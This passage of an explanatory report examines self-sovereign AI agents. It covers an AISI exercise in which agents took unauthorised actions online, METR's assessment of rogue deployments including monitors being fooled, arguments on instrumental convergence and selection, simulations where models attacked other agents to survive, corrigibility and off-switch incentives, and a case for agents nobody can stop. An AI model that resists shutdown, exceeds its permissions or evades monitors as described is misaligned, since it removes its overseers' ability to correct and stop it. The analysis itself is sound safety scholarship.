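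AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one of these incidents, which happened in July 2026 during a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI noticed the activity after about three days and then shut everything down within roughly an hour.

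One of the agents left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The agents had not copied themselves. They had not escaped either, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI could end the runs by itself, but it needed GitHub's help to remove what the agent had left there. An agent's project can therefore outlast the agent in a small way without replication, if another agent finds what it left and continues the work.

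The broadest assessment of sustained unauthorised operation is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

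According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. They were good at engineering but weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a rogue model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Companies can read their models' written reasoning, so METR expected current models to find defeating the monitors much harder than the researcher did.

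METR acknowledges that companies could drop out of the exercise without an announcement and could remove confidential details from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not consider central. These limits could have made the report too favorable to the companies, though the companies had no right to approve its conclusions. The report also covers only models from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

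The reassuring part of METR's verdict applies to agents on a company's own machines, where one organisation can search every computer and switch any of them off. No single organisation would have that much access to a lineage spread across many hosting firms. But the lineage would have to pay for its computing, which a rogue deployment inside a company gets for free.

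## Why such an agent might seek to survive and grow

A lineage of agents lasts only if its copies keep earning money, copying themselves and evading the people trying to remove them. An agent might do all this because someone told it to survive, because surviving helps it do something else, or because the agents that didn't do it are gone. The explanation matters because a developer can delete an instruction to survive, but an agent that has to keep running to finish its work has a reason to survive regardless of its instructions about survival. And if removal leaves behind the agents that are hardest to remove, traits that help agents survive can become common without any agent planning for it.

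### Survival as an instruction

Conway Research tells each automaton that it must pay to exist, and Qu and colleagues describe long-term survival as a typical objective for a self-sovereign agent. An agent with that objective would try to survive because it was assigned to, without needing a hidden motive. Developers can also require agents to shut down, as Spore.fun's did for agents whose coins failed.

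The other typical objective that Qu and colleagues give is steady revenue. This gives an agent a reason to keep running even though survival isn't part of the objective, because an agent that has stopped running earns no revenue. This is a special case of an argument that AI researchers and philosophers have debated since 2008.

### Survival as a means

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, summarised the argument in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so allowing that would be very bad for its goal. He predicted that such a robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls these tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless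 explicitly counteracted".

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some means are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge, and people can do useful things without one, as when they file a tax return to avoid trouble.

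Applied to survival and resources, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that it can still advance in the future.
2. For most such goals, it will achieve more if it is still running, still has the same goal and has more resources.
3. The agent is capable enough to work this out.
4. Pursuing survival and resources doesn't cost the agent more than it gains, and nothing else it values rules it out.

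If all four are true, the agent will try to survive and to acquire resources. Critics have challenged every one of them.

### Does the agent have a lasting goal?

Many agents do not seek to survive or grow. A coding agent that is fixing a bug has little reason to be running next month. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face never tried to obtain replacement computing power, as one would expect if their goal ended with the task. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why an intelligent system must have desires at all, when most technology works without them, although he assumes for the sake of argument that it does. The experiments on goal drift showed that some agents drift from an assigned goal within a few dozen rounds.

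The argument that an agent might seek to survive and grow applies better to a self-sovereign agent than to most others. An instruction to earn steady revenue has no end date, and an agent that kept forgetting it would probably run out of money. The argument requires only that the agent reliably acts on this aim, whether or not the aim is its own in any deeper sense.

### Is survival useful for most goals?

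In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this claim. They studied Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that no other rule can outperform.

An agent might face a choice between two paths. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave, and the other leads to three places where it could stay permanently. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. If the second path led to 99 such places instead of three, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99% of assignments.

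Turner and colleagues proved that this kind of counting works for any set of rewards, as long as the world has the right symmetry. Roughly, the options on one side of the fork must include a copy of the options on the other. They applied the result to Pac-Man, where the game ends if a ghost catches the player, and found that most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

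The proof covers agents that choose perfectly in fully observable worlds with a finite number of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of perfect choice and extends the result to a wide range of "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that someone could direct toward different outcomes by changing their settings. This answers the objection that no real AI system chooses perfectly.

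A bigger limitation is that the proof counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers are more likely to write some reward functions than others, so 18 in 24 is not the chance that a real system would avoid shutdown. This is one of Thorstad's main objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He argues that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about an agent's designers shows at most that they need to use some judgement. A designer who gave shutdown the top reward whenever an overseer asked for it would have picked one of the other six assignments. The problem of corrigibility is whether designers can do that reliably.

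It is also unclear what has to survive. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself exactly, so an agent may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. It does have reason to preserve its final goal, because a successor with the same goal will keep pursuing it. On this reasoning, an agent at Level 3 could accept the loss of a machine if other copies were running elsewhere, but it would resist a change to the instructions they all share.

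Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. On their account, an agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal is not irrational for no longer pursuing it. This is a good argument against the claim that changing one's goals is irrational in itself, but it works less well for an agent that learns on Monday that its developer will rewrite its goal on Friday. On Monday the agent still has the old goal, and preventing the change would serve that goal.

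### Does it follow that the agent will pursue survival?

An agent needs little intelligence to work out that survival is useful. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument and explained it to friends. Thorstad objects that theorists imagine agents that can outwit humanity but cannot grasp or respond to the reasons against doing so. He thinks anyone who expects more capable models to ignore those reasons has to argue for it, because existing models already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements.

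Gallow's main objection is that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

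To test the argument more generally, Gallow imagined a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. He then asked whether rationality alone would make her more likely to choose some acts than others. He found that she tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, and give her more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or resources.

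The last of Sia's biases looks like Turner's result, since an agent that keeps running usually has more choices than one that has stopped. But Gallow notes that an act that opens up more choices also leaves more to chance, so two of the biases can favor different acts, and he doesn't know which would be stronger in a given decision. He also says that critics of his argument should question how he assigns probabilities to desires. He lets Sia's desires for different possible worlds vary independently, so she might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate one with 1,001. Real goals rarely vary this way, since a developer who wants revenue wants it in nearly every situation, and money and working computers help in nearly all of them.

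Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) falls between the two camps. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not predict much, because it is often impossible to say which options would give an agent more power without knowing what it wants. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which an agent that writes blog posts to pay for its server does not have.

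Much of this dispute concerns catastrophe. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The corresponding claim about a self-sovereign agent is the much weaker one that an agent told to earn revenue will pay next month's server bill rather than simply stop. This claim doesn't depend on what agents with random goals would do on average, because the agent's goal is known and paying the bill is an ordinary part of the job. The critics' objections have more force against the further claim that such an agent would lie, steal or fight to avoid being shut down, since those acts have serious downsides and conflict with other things it learned in training.

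### How much growth does the argument support?

An agent that seeks to survive has some reason to accumulate money, but that reason weakens as its reserve grows. In the earlier example of an agent with a $400 reserve, adding a second $400 cut the chance of ruin by 23 percentage points, but adding a third would cut it by only about 9 more.

Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead to unlimited expansion. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to keep checking that it had really made 32. He adds that this holds only if acquiring the extra resources has no relevant drawbacks for the agent. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that cannot get resources easily or that compete with others of similar ability.

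Today's agents are in that position. An agent told to earn as much as possible should start another copy only when it expects the copy to bring in more than it costs. If competition has pushed prices down to running costs, the copy won't do so. An agent told only to cover its costs might build up a reserve and stop there. How much an agent tries to grow therefore depends heavily on how its developer words the objective and how profitable its work is.

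### Survival through selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection can act on AI agents whether or not they reason about survival. Selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others, even if the individuals aren't alive. AI agents vary in their models and instructions, copies resemble the agents they come from, and agents that earn more can pay for more copies.

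Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives the example of two AI systems. One is easy to switch off, and the other is so involved in a company's daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The company is more likely to keep the second, and other companies are then more likely to copy it. Neither system has to intend this. Hendrycks calls such behaviour "selfish" in the biologist's sense, meaning that it spreads the agent's own design at others' expense.

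A small advantage in growth rate can have a large effect. Suppose that 1% of agents belong to a type whose numbers grow by 5% a week, while the rest grow by 3%. The ratio of fast-growing agents to slow-growing ones then rises by about 1.9% a week (1.05/1.03). The fast-growing type makes up 2.7% of the population after one year, 17% after three years and 60% after five, even if every developer would have preferred the slow-growing type.

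At these rates even the slow type would multiply more than two thousandfold in five years, so the agents would run out of customers before then. The shift could still continue, because when agents compete for a fixed amount of work, the type that wins more of it grows relative to the other.

The example depends on the fast agents passing on whatever makes them fast. If two in five of their new copies lost the trait, the fast type would grow by only 3% a week and would no longer outgrow the others. Copies that share one private model and one set of instructions may also differ too little for selection to have much effect. The advantage of two percentage points would also have to last for years, but a way of making money that works this year may not work next year.

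Correction can also cancel the advantage. If overseers removed an extra 2% of the fast agents each week, that type would no longer gain on the others. If they removed an extra 4%, its share would fall from 1% to about 0.3% in a year. They would have to recognise agents of that type, but they wouldn't have to catch them all. Hendrycks accepts that companies and countries could stop the competition altogether by coordinating, though he thinks this coordination would have to be unprecedented.

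Luck matters most in small populations. Spore.fun came closer than any other project to deliberate evolution, but its agents' success depended largely on memecoin prices and snipers, so there is little sign that selection favoured any particular trait.

The traits that selection favours also depend on who is choosing. An agent that supports itself by selling work needs satisfied customers, which could favour honest and careful agents over selfish ones. Hendrycks replies that a system that only looks useful can spread just as well as one that is useful. He is right where customers can't check the work, as with GPT-5.5's faked picture of a bathroom. Selection should reward real quality more when the work is easy to check, as with computer code that either passes its tests or fails them.

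### Would profit-seeking agents turn to crime?

The drift into illegal work that Qu and colleagues warn about could happen by trial and error. An agent that tries many tactics and keeps those that make money could end up sending spam or phishing messages, even if its developer never suggested it. The false invoices in the Bottleneck Labs test are a small example of how this drift could begin. Unlike ordinary malware, which does what its author wrote, an agent could refine a fraud based on the results. It could also hire people for any part of a crime that needs someone physically present.

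Competition would increase the incentive to cheat, because when honest work barely covers running costs, even a small profit from fraud could decide which agents survive. Hendrycks adds that an agent with weak rules has more options than one with strict rules. For example, an agent told only not to get caught can choose to take a safe, profitable illegal opportunity that an agent told never to break the law must refuse.

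However, having more options helps an agent only if it chooses well among them. An agent caught cheating can lose its platform account and its stablecoins. Strict rules can also earn an agent money. Bostrom notes that an agent might miss out on good deals if partners can't trust it to keep its agreements, so it may gain by committing to honesty in a way others can verify. Remote attestation could show a client which program an agent is running and which rules the program contains, but it couldn't prove that a language model would follow them.

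Qu and colleagues reply that alignment training narrows the tactics an agent will consider. A model that has learned to treat fraud as unacceptable may never try it, even when it would be profitable. The earlier tests of coding agents only partly support this, since one model upheld security despite instructions to the contrary, while another gave way on privacy. Qu and colleagues expect alignment to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

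Training can work well on individual agents and still fail to keep the population from becoming mostly criminal. Suppose it stops 99 agents in 100 from committing crimes, but crime lets the remaining 1% grow by 5% a week instead of 3%. As in the selection example, most agents would be criminals after five years. People can also strip refusals out of models with published weights, so there will probably always be some exceptions. But crime attracts attention from victims, platforms and the police, and an extra 2% chance of removal each week would cancel the growth advantage. Whether the population drifts into crime therefore depends at least as much on how often criminal agents get caught as on how well developers train them, and nobody has measured either rate for self-sustaining agents.

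### Agents in simulated scarcity

Researchers have also tested whether language models try to survive when nobody asks them to. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models on a 30-by-30 grid in a version of the Sugarscape simulation. Moving used two units of energy and staying put used one. An agent could gather energy, share it, reproduce using 150 units, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers told the agents about these actions and that they would die if their energy ran out, but gave them no goal. When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps.

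In a harsher test, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood next to each other, with no other energy on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models attacked in 50%, but the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

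Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks in the original version may reflect a genuine survival instinct, learned from the many examples of reasoning about survival in human writing. GPT-4o may instead have been continuing the kind of story suggested by the prompt, which used the words "die" and "kill". Agents also received status reports that gave their age in "steps survived" and listed their descendants. Milder alternatives to "kill" made little difference, but they report no version without "die". Every attack rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials of each version. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials out of six and then in one out of six, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

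Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models obeyed every time. When the treasure lay beyond poison that the instructions said would soon kill any agent stepping on it, four models obeyed in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time. An agent that dies on the way cannot deliver the treasure, so turning back may show only that it understood the task. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also never attacked another agent, although Masumori and Ikegami warn that larger models are more aggressive.

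In other laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down before they finished a task. Critics attribute much of this behavior to instructions that left unclear whether the task or the shutdown should come first.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, came closer to separating an instruction to survive from a practical need to survive. They ran 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it ran out of energy. New energy came only from solving cybersecurity puzzles, and there were three puzzles a day. The agents could also hold elections, make promises and give one another energy.

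In four worlds, Zhang and Shang deleted the instruction to survive but kept the rule that agents without energy drop out. The agents continued to rescue one another, meaning they gave energy to an agent that had too little to cover the next daily deduction. Rescues rose slightly, by an average of 0.5 per world. In another four worlds, Zhang and Shang kept the instruction but removed the consequences of running out of energy. Compared with matching worlds under the normal rules, transfers fell from 41 to 1 and rescues from 12 to none. The agents still competed for the puzzles, and they contested 89 elections.

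The agents seem to have responded more to the consequences of running out of energy than to being told to survive. This fits the instrumental argument, since an agent without energy could do nothing else in these worlds. But a rescue keeps another agent running, so it is only indirect evidence about self-preservation. Four worlds are also too few to rule out a modest effect of the wording.

Whatever drove their behavior, the agents were poor at supporting themselves. In the twelve worlds of the main experiment, they earned about 1.2 units and spent nearly 5 for each day an agent was active. In the four worlds without the instruction to survive, every agent eventually ran out of energy, as agents also did under the normal rules.

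## What human oversight needs, and what is lost

An agent that tries to keep running does limited damage if people can intervene when it goes wrong. To intervene, they need to be able to see what the agent is doing, correct it, limit its resources, stop it, and hold someone responsible. A self-sovereign agent escapes these five powers in stages. The table shows what each power depends on and the level at which people normally lose it.

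| Power | What it rests on | Where it normally fails | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Logs, and someone able to read them | Level 3, when the records are spread over many hosts; earlier in sealed hardware | Payments on public blockchains |
| Correct | Access to the agent's instructions, code and model weights | Level 3, when a change has to reach every copy; at Level 4 the agent may also undo it | The owner of a private model can retrain it |
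| Limit resources | Someone who pays the bills | Level 2 | Stablecoin issuers can freeze coins |
| Stop | A host that can switch the agent off | Level 3 | The owner of a private model can cut it off, and hosts can act together |
| Hold responsible | An identifiable owner | Any level, if the person who launched it is anonymous | Courts may reach people who profit from it |

People lose the power to limit an agent's resources first, and they may not miss it while a host can still switch the agent off. But a budget is the gentlest form of control, because it caps the damage an agent can do while letting useful work continue. The power to see what an agent is doing matters most in practice, since nobody can use the other powers on an agent they haven't noticed. In the AISI exercise, staff took far longer to notice the agents' activity than to shut it down.

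Hu and Rong find that each of the usual methods of oversight depends on a power that people lose over sovereign agents. Human approval needs a point at which the agent has to wait for a person. Moderation needs a platform that can suspend the agent, and auditing needs access to the inside of the system, which sealed hardware blocks. Impact assessments take place before release, but anyone can launch an agent on an open network without permission, and the agent may change afterwards. They conclude that these methods become "categorically inapplicable". That is too strong, because remote attestation lets an auditor confirm which published code a sealed chip is running, and several parties were able to hinder Tornado Cash even though none of them could end it.

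### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which developers must design so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and guard against trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

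Article 14 therefore covers seeing and stopping, but only part of correcting, because reversing one decision is a weaker power than changing the system that made it. The article does not mention control over a system's money. The Act deals with responsibility elsewhere, through duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems. A Level 1 agent could meet these requirements, but a Level 3 agent with no shared weak point could meet them only if its developer had built in a stop command that worked on every copy.

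The requirement is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Many self-sovereign agents would fall outside Article 14 even then. An agent that sells blog posts is probably not high-risk, though one that recruits workers might be. The rules also exempt most high-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether an agent rewriting its own code would count as such a change. If it did, the duties would fall on a supplier or user the authorities might be unable to find.

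### Corrigibility

Once nobody can force an agent to stop, people can only ask it to. Whether it complies depends on its corrigibility, its disposition to accept correction and shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four requirements. A corrigible agent

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
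- repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, and creates only agents that are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues then studied a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 points on its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and its developers award it 2 points for shutting down if somebody presses it. The agent loses 8 points by being shut down, so it has a reason to hide its mistakes or block the button. If the award is 15 points, the agent gains by being shut down and has a reason to behave alarmingly until someone presses the button. An award of exactly 10 points removes both incentives, but only until the agent's expected score on its normal goal changes.

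A method called utility indifference adjusts the reward for shutting down as the agent's prospects change, so that shutdown is always worth as much to the agent as carrying on. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent built this way shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, but they also found two serious faults in the method.

The first concerns the agent's successors. Because the award makes up for anything the agent loses in a shutdown, the agent will not give up anything, however small, to make sure that the machines or programs it builds shut down when someone presses the button. A Level 3 agent of this kind would leave the shutdown mechanism out of its copies if that saved a cent.

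The second fault is that the agent can gain by arranging to be shut down whenever things go badly. Suppose it will score 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so carrying on is always worth 10 points. The award for shutdown has to match the value of carrying on, so it is also 10 points, and the agent values the whole plan at 10. An agent that couldn't reach its button could get the same result by doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people shut it down.

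Penalties for deception don't solve the problem either, because an agent that gains from misleading people will look for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted a design in which the agent has no incentive to deceive, but had not found one. It is also hard to say what shutting down should involve. An agent with customers and hired workers might first have to finish some jobs and return some money, so part of it would have to keep running.

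These proofs concern agents that maximise a score, and it isn't clear that language models do. Developers can train a language model to stop when asked, and it will usually comply. But they have no proof that it will, and can only test how far its compliance extends.

A corrigible agent that no one can stop is also close to a contradiction. If a known person can end every copy by asking, that person can in practice override the agent, so it is not sovereign in Hu and Rong's sense. But this power would last only as long as the agent remained willing to comply. The agent would also have to recognise the right person, because competitors would soon shut down an agent that obeyed a stop request from anyone.

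### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a reason an agent would choose to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human. The robot can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human.

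Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the human knows which.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Deferring is worth 6 more than acting, because the human prevents a loss of 20 that would otherwise happen 30% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with this aim never does worse by deferring to a rational human who knows the action's value, and does strictly better whenever it is uncertain whether the action would help or harm. The human's decision gives the robot information about the action's value, so the robot has a reason to keep the off switch.

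This reason disappears if no such human exists. An agent whose developer has died or abandoned it could wait forever for an answer. Waiting would then be worth 0, while acting would be worth 1 on average. Deferring to someone who presses the switch at random is also worse than acting. If half of the actions go through, deferring is worth 0.5. An agent could hire an adviser, but it would have a reason to defer only if the adviser knew what was good for the people affected and cared about it.

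An agent also loses its reason to defer if it aims only for revenue. Suppose an action earns $10 whether it helps people or harms them, and the human blocks it 30% of the time. Acting at once earns $10, while deferring earns an average of $7. The human's knowledge of the harm is useless to this agent. It might still consult people who know which deals are profitable, or obey someone who could punish it, but it would have no reason of its own to let anyone stop it. The standard example of a self-sovereign agent is one whose developer told it to earn steady revenue, so the game's comforting result doesn't apply to it.

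The result has limits even for an agent that wants what people want, because people make mistakes. In the example, deferring beats acting as long as the human makes the right call more than about 54% of the time. But if the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, the human has to be right about 98% of the time for deferring to be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They assumed a particular pattern of human error, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises as typically unrealistic. That paper solves the game for any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot might have, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

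The agent's incentive to defer also shrinks as it learns. An agent that has watched people for years may be nearly certain what they want, and so have little to gain from asking. If it is certain and wrong, the off switch fails when people need it most. Soares and colleagues had already raised a version of this problem. They imagined an agent that is unsure what satisfies people and sets out to learn, but never doubts its programmers' faulty definition of satisfaction. It might investigate which drugs produce the most satisfaction, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

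Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The game has a single round, and the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn elsewhere whether the action was good, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. The human in the game also knows everything relevant. If a robot had run a test that the human hadn't seen, and knew that the action was good, it could do better for the human by bypassing a mistaken refusal. Making an agent less certain strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. A developer who wants income from an agent would therefore be tempted to make it more confident than it should be.

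### Would a well-aligned agent need an off switch?

Some people would argue that losing oversight matters only for badly designed agents, because stopping an agent with good values can only prevent it from doing good. The argument's premises are that the agent's values are right at launch, that they stay right, and that people can verify both.

**The values are right at launch.** Developers who have worked hard to give their models good values don't assume that they have succeeded. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, and which it uses to train them. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says that "AI training is still far from perfect" and that any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. Many self-sovereign agents would start with a greater risk of having the wrong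 values, because someone would take a model trained for general helpfulness and tell it to make money. People also disagree about which values are right, and an agent launched by one person would affect strangers who had no say in its values.

**The values stay right.** In the experiments on goal drift, the newest models held to their instructions well, but some picked up bad habits from a weaker model's history. Such errors have many chances to enter a line of agents that copy themselves. If each copy has a 99% chance of inheriting its parent's values intact, and errors are never repaired, a line that copies itself once a week has a 59% chance of still having the original values after a year. A Level 4 agent also rewrites its own code. Careful agents might check their successors and repair the errors, but the agent doing the checking could have the same fault.

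**People can verify both.** Even if an agent passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving, people can't confidently rule out that it misbehaves in 0.3% of cases, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. If it takes 1,000 actions a day, about three a day would be bad. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's later work. Trhlik and colleagues found that models' trade-offs shift between settings, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

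Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Good values make an off switch less necessary, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knew exactly what a human valued could still lack some fact the human had, and choose a course the human knew to be disastrous. For example, an agent with perfect values might send money to a fraudulent charity, and someone who knew about the fraud would need a way to stop the payment.

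### The case for keeping override power

Anthropic's constitution argues for oversight without assuming that Claude's values are bad. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to put "broad safety", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, above its other ethical principles for now, because people need to be able to find and correct flaws in a model's values before the flaws spread. They don't claim that safety matters more than ethics in the end. They want Claude to keep this priority even when its other values seem to conflict with it, and "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". An agent with subtly bad values might be just as confident as one with good values, so people can't use confidence to tell which agents they can safely leave alone.

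Anthropic asks Claude to accept human oversight, but writes that "being overseeable in our sense does not mean blind obedience", even to Anthropic's own instructions. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not use deception or sabotage to keep the appropriate people from stopping it.

The case for keeping an off switch can be strong even when an agent probably has good values, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the chance of good values is 95%. If the agent's values are good, keeping the switch does 1 unit of harm, through occasional mistaken shutdowns. If they are bad, having no switch does 100 units. The expected harm is then 0.95 units with the switch and 5 units without it. Removing the switch becomes the better choice when the chance of bad values falls below about 1%. If bad values would do 10,000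 units of harm instead of 100, that threshold drops to about one in 10,000. The case for the switch can therefore weaken as people learn to check an agent's values.

Some critics think Anthropic has made the problem harder for itself. According to a comment on LessWrong's discussion of *Claude’s new constitution*, several people prefer what the commenter describes as OpenAI's strategy of making models obey orders. They worry that a model trained to have long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should undermine human control for the greater good. A model that only carries out the day's instructions has no such goal to pursue. The worry is reasonable for a company's assistant, but obedience offers little protection once no one is giving an agent orders. A self-sovereign agent told to survive or earn money also has a long-term goal, whichever company trained its model.

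### The case for eventual independence

In November 2026 AI executives argued in public about how much control people should eventually hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, written for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She attributes to them, and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the argument that once an AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, which they say should largely replace human drivers once statistics show that they are safer. Amodei had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we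 really want to turn it over". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives rejected the idea, without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people in AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it.

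Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

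As Castro observes, the executives' public positions are closer than they sounded in the argument. None of the statements quoted in these reports calls for an AI that nobody can switch off, and the comparison with driverless cars doesn't support one either. A car that drives better than a person should perhaps drive without interference, but its maker can still recall it, and a regulator can take the whole fleet off the road. The safety statistics are a reason to give the car more autonomy but not to make it sovereign, because the benefit comes from the driving and would be the same with an off switch.

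A better argument for independence is that people who can override an agent could misuse that power. A government could use it to silence an agent that published evidence of corruption, a company could use it to crush a competitor, and a thief could steal it. Maxwell's StorJ would have kept files online for anyone who paid, and whoever held a single off switch would have controlled all of them. On this view, a trustworthy agent that nobody can stop might protect people better than one controlled by whoever is in power.

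Societies already give some institutions independence for similar reasons. Judges and central bankers can usually make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs, but legislatures can change the laws that protect them, and those who abuse their position can be removed. Their independence works by making interference slow, public and dependent on many people. If an agent's stop key were divided among several holders in different countries and with different interests, the agent would have much of the same protection, and people could still stop it if its values turned out to be wrong.

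## Who answers for the harm, and whether the agent can be a legal person

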